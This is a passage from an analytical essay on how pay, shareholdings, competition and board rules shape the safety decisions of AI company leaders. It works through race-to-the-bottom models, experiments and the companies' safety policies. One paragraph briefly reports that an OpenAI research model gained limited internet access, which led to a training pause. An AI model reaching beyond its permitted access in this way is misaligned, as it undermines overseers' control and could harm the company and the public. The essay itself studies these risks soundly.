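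This assumes that the share price is the only condition. Musk's awards also require a Mars colony or data centres in space, and SpaceX called both "improbable" in its filing. If there is a 1% chance of meeting the project condition whichever plan the company chooses, the milestone share adds less than a dollar to any row of the table. The cautious plan is then worth $500, the bold one $500.75 and the wasteful one $450.80. The executive has almost no reason to prefer the bold plan to the cautious one, but still has a strong reason to avoid the wasteful one. Musk's awards are structured like options, but for now his ordinary shares probably affect his decisions much more.

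That could change for the smaller award. Its lowest market-value target, about $1.1 trillion, was already below the $1.75 trillion at which SpaceX expected to go public, so the main obstacle is building the data centres. Computing power in space is part of SpaceX's AI business, and if the data centres start to look feasible, Musk will have a strong personal incentive to finish them.

Some observers doubt that the awards are mainly about money. Eric Hoffmann, a pay consultant, said in *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion ‘Mars-shot’ pay at SpaceX* (Gerut, 2026) that Musk had no chance of meeting the project goals and wanted complete control of the company. The shares carry votes even before Musk earns them. SpaceX said in its filing that the larger award was meant to encourage Musk to achieve the company's long-term objectives. Musk and SpaceX did not reply when Maloney asked for comment.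 Musk already had a majority of the votes without the awards, so a desire for control explains them less fully than Hoffmann suggests. The extra votes would still help him keep that majority if the company issued more shares.

### Does having no shares remove the incentive?

If owning shares makes a leader hurry, Altman's lack of them should give him the least reason to hurry of any founder here. *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he and OpenAI's chief financial officer told staff in 2024 that investors were worried about his lack of shares. Their worry fits Jensen and Meckling's model, in which a manager who owns no shares bears none of the cost of wasting the company's money.

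At the time, OpenAI was reportedly considering giving Altman 7% of the company, worth about $10 billion. He told staff there were no plans for a "giant equity stake". Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said the directors had discussed whether equity would be beneficial but had not discussed specific figures or made a decision. A possible later grant can also be an incentive, because a leader who expects one gains from a higher valuation in the meantime. Outsiders can't tell whether or how much that possibility influenced Altman.

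By October 2026 Altman regretted having no shares. He told Vanity Fair that having none had been a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think about the world that way. According to Dina, he said he used to be very motivated by money but had nothing more he wanted to buy. When asked whether he did the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true". He then described the job as the most interesting and impactful in the world, and as a chance to leave a mark.

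People usually describe their own motives flatteringly, so an admission about power is slightly stronger evidence than a denial of greed. But Altman agreed only that power was a better description than money, and he described his own motives as interesting work and impact. An interview also can't show what he would do if safety and influence conflicted.

His answer does suggest why removing the shares might not remove the pressure to release products. Suppose the executive in the simplified version of Holmström and Milgrom's model gets satisfaction *f*, in fame or influence, from each unit of product work, on top of the bonus β. The condition for product work becomes

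*t*₁ + *k*·*t*₂ = β + *f*

so fame has exactly the same effect as a bonus. With *k* at ½ and *s*, the satisfaction from safety work, at 1, an executive with no bonus and no interest in fame does one unit of safety work and no product work. If *f* is 2, the executive does two units of product work and no safety work, still without any bonus. The board can set β to zero, but it has no direct way to reduce *f*.

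A wish for fame could make a leader either reckless or cautious, depending partly on what other people admire. A leader who wants historians to admire them has a lot to lose from a disaster, and would find safety work more satisfying if people came to honour companies for careful testing.

### Altman's investments outside OpenAI

According to The Business Index, Altman was worth about $3.2 billion in September 2026. Almost all of it must come from outside OpenAI. *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*, a June 2024 Wall Street Journal article, put his holdings at $2.8 billion or more and found that some of the companies he held stakes in were doing business with OpenAI or hoping to.

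When Reddit, the discussion site, went public in early 2024, Altman and entities connected with him owned about 8.7% of it. That May, OpenAI agreed to a deal to use Reddit's content. A stake of that size would gain $8.7 million for every $100 million the deal added to Reddit's market value. Altman also chaired Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and had put $375 million into it. In 2024, Helion was in talks to sell electricity to OpenAI.

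OpenAI responded that other people made these decisions. When it announced the Reddit deal, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent directors had approved it. Altman stayed out of the talks with Helion, according to The Wall Street Journal. Taylor told the newspaper that Altman had followed OpenAI's policies and been open about his investments.

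These safeguards address the most obvious danger, that OpenAI pays too much to a company because Altman owns part of it. They are less useful for broad strategy. A decision to build many more data centres increases demand for electricity, which helps companies that hope to sell it, even if OpenAI never signs a contract with any of them. Altman can't recuse himself from deciding how fast OpenAI should grow, because that is central to his job.

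This does not mean that Altman's investments influenced OpenAI's strategy. OpenAI's competitors, whose leaders do not hold those investments, have also built data centres as fast as they could.

### Influence, status and a place in history

Economists use the term "private benefits of control" for the rewards a person gets from running a company and does not share with the other owners. Some are financial, such as the ability to steer contracts to friends. Others are harder to price, such as access to presidents, public attention and a place in history.

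Non-financial rewards are unusually easy to see at Anthropic because all seven founders have nearly the same stake and pay. Amodei therefore gains almost nothing financially from being chief executive rather than, say, chief architect. Whatever makes the top job more attractive to him than another co-founder's job must be something else, perhaps influence, a sense of duty or a liking for the work.

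Musk has been more direct about wanting influence. Maloney reported that while Tesla was working out his latest pay deal, Musk said he did not want to build "a robot army" unless he had at least strong influence over the company. He may want power, or he may think a robot army would be dangerous in anyone else's hands. These motives are hard to tell apart, because someone who sincerely believes they are the safest person to control a technology will seek control as eagerly as someone who simply enjoys power.

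Noam Wasserman, who studies founders, has tried to measure how much money people give up for control. *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) argues that most founders eventually have to choose between becoming rich and staying in charge, since a start-up needs money and skilled people, and investors often want control in return for the money. In the 212 American start-ups he examined from the late 1990s and early 2000s, half of the founders were no longer chief executive after three years. Fewer than a quarter were still in charge when their company went public.

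Wasserman's later paper, *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), used data on 6,130 American start-ups to compare how investors valued companies depending on whether the founder kept the chief executive's job, control of the board, both or neither. Each additional form of control the founder kept was associated with a valuation 17% to 22% lower. At 20%, a company worth $100 million if the founder kept neither would be worth about $80 million if the founder kept one and $64 million if the founder kept both.

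Wasserman's explanation is that founders who keep control attract less money and talent. But weak companies may also leave their founders in control because no investor cares enough to demand it. Founders of the most promising companies can refuse investors' demands, which could bias the comparison the other way. And a founder who accepts a lower valuation to keep control may not value control for its own sake, since some founders probably overestimate how well they run the company.

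The leaders of the frontier AI companies are also far from typical. Musk and Zuckerberg kept control and became extremely rich without visibly having to choose between the two, so we can't tell from their success which they prefer. Altman came closer to choosing, because he ran OpenAI for years without shares. But he now calls that a mistake, so it is weak evidence that he would always put influence before money.

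### Does a promise to give the money away weaken the incentive?

The Anthropic pledge would reduce a founder's interest in the share price by four-fifths, from $199 million to $40 million for each 1% rise, but only if the founder didn't care about the causes that receive the money.

Suppose a founder values a dollar for those causes at *c* times a dollar for themselves. A 1% rise in the price is then worth

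(0.2 + 0.8*c*) × $199 million

to that founder. If *c* is zero, this is $40 million. If *c* is ½, it is about $120 million, and if *c* is 1, it is the full $199 million, as though there were no pledge. A person with $4 billion left may well think that another dollar does more good in a poor country than in their own account. For them *c* is greater than 1, and a rise in the price matters more than it would if they had to keep all the money.

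Even a founder who doesn't care about charity might care about the share price almost as much after giving. If nearly all of their wealth is in Anthropic, a 1% rise in the share price makes them about 1% richer whether they have $20 billion or $4 billion. Economists often assume that people respond to percentage changes in wealth, and if so, the pledge doesn't change the incentive.

Anthropic's other charitable plans give its leaders another reason to want a higher share price. The company has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of its stock, into a charitable fund. According to Canelakes, the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported is the $83 offer price. The first addition could come at about $124.50 a share and would be worth roughly $42 billion. As with Musk's awards, a small rise in the price near the target could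 release a very large sum, although here the money would go to charity.

A founder who wants to help others presumably also cares about the people AI might harm, and could decide that a higher share price isn't worth the risk. But that restraint would come from the founder's concern for others, which could exist without a pledge.

The pledge also leaves the founders' influence mostly intact. Sataua pointed out that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the founders' controlling vote is used. In 2015, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, made a similar promise to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives, but he planned to keep majority control for the foreseeable future. Musk wrote in October 2026 that he would give every child in America a share of his SpaceX stock. If he meant one share each, that would be about 1.5% of what he owns.

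A completed gift is better evidence of generosity than a promise. Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares, a little under 2% of his holding, into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. According to Lichtenberg, he no longer owns those shares but still votes them. Larger gifts may have to wait because the founders face selling restrictions for up to a year after the offering, though some shares are eligible for release after about six months.

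Donors can also care about the share price on the day they give, since American tax deductions for gifts of shares generally depend on it. In *Deductio ad Absurdum*, David Yermack (2009) studied large gifts of shares by chairmen and chief executives of public companies and found that they often came just before sharp falls in the share price. Some executives seem to have backdated their gifts to increase the tax benefit. Yermack's findings show that executives who are giving shares away can still have a strong interest in the price, but they are not evidence that Anthropic's founders would backdate gifts.

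## Does competition make leaders less careful?

A leader who didn't care about money or fame might still cut testing short if a less careful rival were about to win. Competition could therefore make a company less careful without any change in its leader's pay or values.

### How a race can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several companies compete to build the first transformative AI, and only one can win. Each company has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The company with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so any increase in safety reduces a company's progress by the same amount. The winner's AI works well with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

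A company gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what the paper calls enmity. At *e* = 0 the company doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A leader can have a high *e* without hating a rival, for example by sincerely believing that the rival would misuse the technology.

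Suppose one of two companies is ahead by 0.2, both know this, and *e* is ½. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level just over 0.2 below the leader's.

| Leading company's safety | Follower's payoff if it stays behind | Follower's payoff if it cuts safety enough to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

If the leading company takes every precaution, the follower does better by cutting corners and winning. The leading company then has to cut its own safety to stay in front. It stops cutting at a safety level of 0.4, where the follower no longer gains by overtaking, and wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

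In general, the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*) by staying behind and *s* − Δ by winning, where Δ is the size of the lead. The two are equal when

*s* = Δ / *e*

so the winner is safer when its lead is large and when its rival minds losing less. If Δ is larger than *e*, the winner can take every precaution. The paper gives all companies the same enmity, but only the follower's appears in this calculation. A company that trusts its rival completely may still have to take risks because the rival doesn't trust it.

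The paper also calculates the average risk when capabilities vary by chance. The table applies the paper's formulas to capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Companies and enmity | Risk if no company knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two, *e* = ½ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
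| Five, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five, *e* = ½ | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More companies, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more information all raise the risk here. A company that knows a rival is just behind can tell whether cutting a corner would change who wins, while a company that has no idea how it compares with its rivals can't. But if companies know only their own capabilities, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, adding companies lowers the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak company that took chances.

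The risk also depends on the technology. If capabilities range from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, cutting corners has less effect on who wins. With two companies, full enmity and public capabilities, the wider range lowers the risk from 67% to 30%.

Everyone in the model would gain from an agreement to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates each company's expected payoff as

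*S*/*n* + (1 − *e*)*S*(*n* − 1)/*n*

where *S* is the average safety of the winner and *n* is the number of companies. For two companies with *e* = ½ and public capabilities, *S* is 0.58 and each company can expect about 0.44. If both took every precaution, each could expect 0.75. The difficulty is that a company can also gain by breaking the agreement. In the two-company example, the follower would get 0.5 by keeping its word and almost 0.8 by cheating.

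These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one prize and one winner, while real AI companies sell one model after another to customers who can leave. It also assumes that safety always slows a company down. Later models change some of these assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, places the risk on the company that skips safety procedures and examines when skipping them harms society.

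### Do people behave this way in experiments?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants to play a version of an AI race for money. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

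The results did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. In the fullest versions of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8 to 1.9.

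The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). The effect also depended on what the player had done in the previous round. Every participant was in a race, so the experiment can suggest how people behave during one, but not whether they would have been more careful without it.

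A much larger project, *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), did compare people with and without competition. The researchers asked independent teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs on 18,123 people recruited online. In one design, participants solved puzzles, reported their own scores and received £0.10 for each correct answer they reported. Those in the competitive version also received £0.70 if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen rival. The researchers measured how much people exaggerated. In another design, participants first competed for a £10 prize and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

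On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.085 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the competitive group would behave better than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 48% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. Even this small effect is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers found no clear effect among the half of the designs that other teams had rated highest.

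The results varied a lot between designs. Four produced strong evidence that competition made people behave worse, and one produced equally strong evidence that it made them behave better. Huber and colleagues estimated that the effect in a new experiment of this kind could plausibly range from moderate and negative (−0.48) to fairly small and positive (+0.31). A single experiment, such as the AI race game, therefore provides little evidence about competition in general.

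These participants were strangers competing online for small sums, whereas a chief executive competes with people they know, for far more money, over several years. These differences could make the effect larger, but a chief executive also has a reputation to lose and lawyers to consult, which could make it smaller. The experiments make it unlikely that competition corrupts nearly everyone, but they can't rule out a large effect where cutting corners is the best way to win.

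### Rushed science and lenient garages

Scientists who work out the shapes of proteins are in a race much like the one in the model, because most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to test whether scientists do worse work when they expect more competition.

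They predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists knew before starting. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished these high-ranked structures more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

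Hill and Stein tested whether work on important proteins is lower in quality simply because those proteins are harder to study. They used a comparison group of government-funded scientists whose job was to cover a wide range of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. Quality fell less for important proteins in this group than among other scientists, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. The difference was 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein consider a conservative estimate of the effect of competition. They also ran a survey that randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. Researchers who thought the competition was strong said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

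The scientists rushed even though anyone can look up the quality of a protein structure. Publishing better measurements of AI safety might therefore not be enough to stop companies from hurrying if the largest rewards still go to whoever launches first.

Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. They were possible because a poor protein structure stays in the database until someone improves it. An AI company can often correct a faulty model in the same way, but not if the model has already caused serious harm.

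Competition encouraged garages in New York, for example, to break the law. The state requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to carry it out. A garage that fails a car may lose years of repair work from its owner. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) uses data from 28 million tests between 2007 and 2010. With each additional garage within 0.2 miles, the chance of passing rose by about 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, that is roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that should have failed. The first nearby competitor had about three times the average effect.

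Fraud is a more likely explanation than cleaner cars in areas with many garages. Garages that test only one organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. The link with competition appeared almost entirely in cars from 2000 or earlier, for which the rules made it easier to fake a pass. New garages, which were still looking for customers, responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones.

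### When competition improves conduct

The same paper cites research in which competition made companies better at keeping shelves stocked, delivering on time and, in health care, looking after patients. Customers notice these things and can go elsewhere. Drivers also like lenient emissions tests, but the pollution harms other people. Competition therefore tends to give customers what they value, whether or not that is good for anyone else.

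A business does not want an AI system that deletes its files or leaks its data, so competition gives AI companies a reason to prevent that. But customers have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, such as someone else using the model to build a weapon. Some will prefer the model that refuses fewer requests, as some drivers prefer the garage that fails fewer cars. Evidence that a company's products have become more reliable therefore does not show that the company has become more careful about catastrophic risks.

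### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about their rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their safety rules depend on what their rivals do, and both have explained why in public.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities. In a section on "marginal risk", OpenAI wrote that another company releasing such a model without comparable safeguards could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. For example, if criminals can already get help from a rival's model, refusing to help them prevents less harm.

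In that case OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done. It must also judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The criticism focused on a sentence that also appears in OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, where OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" after such a release. The next sentence of the announcement lists the conditions for doing so.

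If every company followed these conditions, none could be the first to lower its safeguards, which would prevent one kind of race to the bottom. But if one company ignored them, all the others could lower their safeguards to just above its level. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the overall risk has increased, and its leadership makes the final decision. The requirement to announce any change is probably the strongest protection, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has met it.

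The clause may change. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that OpenAI was revising its approach.

Anthropic made a larger change. The first version of its policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

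Anthropic said it dropped its commitment to pause because of a collective action problem. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company gave Business Insider a shorter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

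Anthropic also wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, and it kept that sentence when it issued version 3.4 in July. Its change goes further than OpenAI's clause in that Anthropic gave up its general commitment in advance, whereas OpenAI must confirm that a rival has acted before lowering its requirements.

A reasonable argument for making the change early is that a company that no longer expects to keep a promise is more honest if it says so before the promise comes due. The new policy also added regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, and outside reviews of some of them. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive. If a company withdraws the promise because competition has made pausing expensive, rivals and governments will have less reason to rely on its other promises.

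Some commitments to delay remain in version 3.0, in an appendix about competitors. Anthropic promised that if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, it would delay a highly capable model until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. It also promised to delay if all its competitors had strong safety measures and it had not yet matched them. The first promise resembles the result of the race model, in which a company with a large lead can act safely. But the first promise's condition is hard to meet. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the best three (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

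These documents are good evidence that the two companies consider their rivals when they write safety rules, but weaker evidence that competition caused the changes. It is easier for a company to blame its rivals than to say it wants to sell more, and either company could have decided that its old rules were impractical. Rules can also change without any change in how carefully a company tests its models.

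There is little evidence about the testing itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. If so, competition may be the reason, but so may better tools. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI starts with automated tests and adds slower expert investigations where it needs them, so a shorter review could be just as thorough. To tell whether it was, outsiders would need to know what each review covered and how many serious problems were found only after release.

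### What did it cost to hold back?

AI companies have also slowed down while their rivals kept going. These decisions are better evidence of care when the company gave up a lot by slowing down, because even a leader who cares little about safety will accept a delay that barely hurts the company.

Axios reported that for two weeks in August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

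A pause in research gives rivals time to catch up and leaves expensive computers idle unless the company can use them for something else. But OpenAI could keep selling its existing models during the pause, and eleven days was short even for that autumn, when Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks. OpenAI also had its own reasons to find out how the model had reached the internet, since a model that escapes its controls could damage the company's systems and reputation as well as harm other people.

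The changes OpenAI made afterwards may eventually delay its work more than the pause did, because they slow every later model a little. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. If it keeps these restrictions when a rival pulls ahead, that will be stronger evidence of care than the pause was.

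Companies have also restricted who can use their models. Google first released Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

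A company that withholds a model loses sales, but it can still use the model for its own research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. A company might therefore delay a release for safety's sake and still gain a technical advantage from the model. Such a delay is good evidence that the company cares about the members of the public who would have used the model, but not that it is willing to fall behind.

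Altman also decided against listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, the year SpaceX and Anthropic went public. Staying private can protect a leader from the short-term pressure seen in the vesting studies. It also gives up a large source of money, which matters to a company with an adjusted third-quarter loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

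But losses of that size are also a reason to avoid a listing, because investors might have offered a disappointing price. Altman gave up very little, since he has no direct equity. His decision could reflect putting safety before money, or waiting for a better time for the company to sell shares.

These decisions show that companies still have choices under competition. If the race were as tight as some descriptions suggest, no company could have risked even an eleven-day pause. But none of them proves that a leader would accept a large and lasting loss for safety.

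### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

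Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became more capable.

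OpenAI could benefit from its proposal. A limit would hold back its rivals first if OpenAI is behind by this measure, and could stop the race while OpenAI is still in front if it is ahead. A public offer to accept limits may also make governments less likely to impose stricter ones. Brockman's fortune is largely in OpenAI shares, so he would gain from anything that protected the company's position.

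Kaplan's reply fits Anthropic's interests too. His stake in Anthropic is about as large as Amodei's, and objecting to the measure leaves the company free to continue until someone finds a better one. He also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A limit set at that level would therefore have allowed most of them, though almost any measure will suit some companies better than others.

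When a leader proposes limits that would also help their own company, the proposal is at most weak evidence that the leader is sincere, but it isn't evidence of insincerity. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the leader really wants limits or only wants to slow down rivals. If both kinds of leader would make the proposal 80% of the time because it helps the company, the observer learns nothing from it. If the proposal would hurt the company, and a sincere leader would still make it 80% of the time but a cynical one only 20%, the observer should become 80% confident that the leader is sincere.

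Companies will only sign an agreement that is in their interests. In the race model, both companies do better if both are careful, and each refuses to go first only because the other might cheat. A leader who sincerely wanted to escape the race would propose a limit that applied to everyone, and Altman and Brockman proposed one. Kaplan's objection would also make sense to a sincere leader, because a limit that is easy to get around could bind only the careful companies.

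In the model, Kaplan's decision to publish Anthropic's figures has both good and bad effects. Companies need information about each other's progress to check whether they are all keeping an agreement. But if the agreement fails, each company can use the same information to see how close its rivals are, which can make the race more dangerous.

Both sides could still provide better evidence of their motives. OpenAI could accept a measure by which it is clearly ahead, or let outsiders check its compliance before its rivals agree to the same. Anthropic could propose a measure that would restrict its own next model. A cynical leader would be much less likely to do any of these.

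### Does a careful company have to stay at the front?

Leaders who worry about AI often defend their own companies by arguing that someone will build the technology anyway, and that a careful company can influence how it is built only if it is one of the leading companies. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it explained its 2026 policy, predicting that a company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research.

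The race model partly supports this defence. The larger a careful company's lead, the more precautions it can take. But it can take few if it is only slightly ahead, and if it is slightly behind, it increases the risk of disaster. Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by 0.4 and enmity (*e*) is ½, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8. If a well-meaning newcomer arrives 0.1 behind the leader and enmity stays the same, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 80% even though the newcomer doesn't win.

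*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. It is responding to supporters of racing, who treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the rival does.

Suppose a company scores 3 if both it and its rival are careful, 4 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the rival races. If the rival's choice is fixed, racing always scores one point more. But suppose the rival races with probability *p* if the company races and *q* if the company is careful. Racing then scores 4 − 3*p* on average and being careful scores 3 − 3*q*, so the company should be careful if that lowers the probability of its rival racing by more than ⅓ (*p* − *q* > ⅓).

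In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players responded to each other, but perhaps not by much. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time after a rival chose Unsafe. The scores in this example are invented and real rivals may respond more or less strongly, so this doesn't settle the argument. It does show that the defence depends on how much rivals speed up or slow down in response to a careful company, which we could in principle measure.

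Researchers could compare the length of companies' testing periods before and after a careful rival unexpectedly releases a model. Shorter testing would suggest that the careful company is adding to the problem it wants to solve, and no change would suggest that its work on frontier models does less harm than critics think. Few companies publish enough about their testing for outsiders to make this comparison.

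If the defence is right, being at the front should also bring influence. GovAI reports that company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, which is some evidence of influence. But Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, when many people still considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the strongest model available. This suggests that a company can influence others without having the best model, although it may still need to be close enough for people to take it seriously. The evidence for the defence would be stronger if a rival had ignored an expensive safeguard when academics or smaller companies proposed it, then adopted it because a leading company had shown that it worked.

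A third test is whether the company ever gives up some of its lead for safety. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead is useful here because the company made the commitment in advance. If Anthropic gained a clear lead and then delayed a model until it could show that the risk was contained, that would support the defence. If it went ahead without showing this, the defence would look much more like an excuse. However, Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a clear lead, so it could avoid the test by always judging that its rivals are close behind.

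Leaders who use this defence may well believe it. But if every leader is convinced that their own company is the safest, each will see a rival's victory as especially dangerous. In the race model, this counts as high enmity, which leads all of them to take fewer precautions.

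## Do boards and voting rules restrain chief executives?

A leader who sincerely believes that their company has to stay at the front may still be wrong, and in most companies the board of directors is the body that can intervene. The board appoints, advises and can dismiss the chief executive, sets their pay and approves major plans. Most directors have other jobs and rely on the chief executive for much of what they know about the company.

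Shareholders elect the directors but rarely choose between candidates. The company usually proposes one person for each seat, and shareholders almost always elect them all. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) point out in *Co-opted Boards* that the chief executive at least approves the list of nominees.

An independent director doesn't work for the company and has no other significant ties to it, such as a consulting contract or a relative among the executives. Since the early 2000s, American stock exchanges have required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes are exempt.

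### How voting rules change who can act

In many companies, every director stands for election each year. On a staggered board only about a third do, so shareholders who want a new majority have to win at two annual meetings.

Supervoting shares, which carry more votes than their portion of the company's value, can make winning impossible. In a typical dual-class company, the public buys shares with one vote each and the founders keep shares with ten. A founder who owns a fraction *x* of the company, all in ten-vote shares, has

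10*x* / (1 + 9*x*)

of the votes if everyone else has one-vote shares. A 5% stake brings 34% of the votes, and anything over one-eleventh (about 9.1%) brings a majority. Such a founder bears only about 9 cents of each dollar the company wastes, but can replace any director who objects. The independent directors can still argue, resign or complain in public.

Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found that about a tenth of the American companies that went public in 2000 gave some shares more votes than others, compared with about 35% of those that went public in 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Meta and SpaceX both have supervoting shares, and that Anthropic's co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

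### How often do boards dismiss a chief executive?

Boards of Fortune 500 companies fire about 2% of their chief executives a year, according to The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011). Taylor (2010) built a model in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* to judge whether that rate is low. In the model, a board gradually learns how able its chief executive is and weighs the benefit of a replacement against the cost of firing. The model matches the actual rate only if the average board behaves as if a firing costs shareholders at least $200 million.

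Taylor attributes most of this to entrenchment: boards keep some chief executives whom shareholders would rather see fired. For example, if a replacement would add $150 million to a company's value and the real cost of the change, such as severance pay, is $50 million, shareholders would gain $100 million. But a board that acts as if the cost were $200 million keeps the chief executive. In the model, removing entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3% if nothing else changed. Taylor adds that shareholders may have accepted some entrenchment in advance, for instance to attract a talented candidate.

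The $200 million is inferred from the model as the amount that would explain why firings are so rare, rather than observed directly. The estimate will therefore be too high if researchers have missed some firings. They may well have, because both the board and the chief executive usually want a departure to look voluntary.

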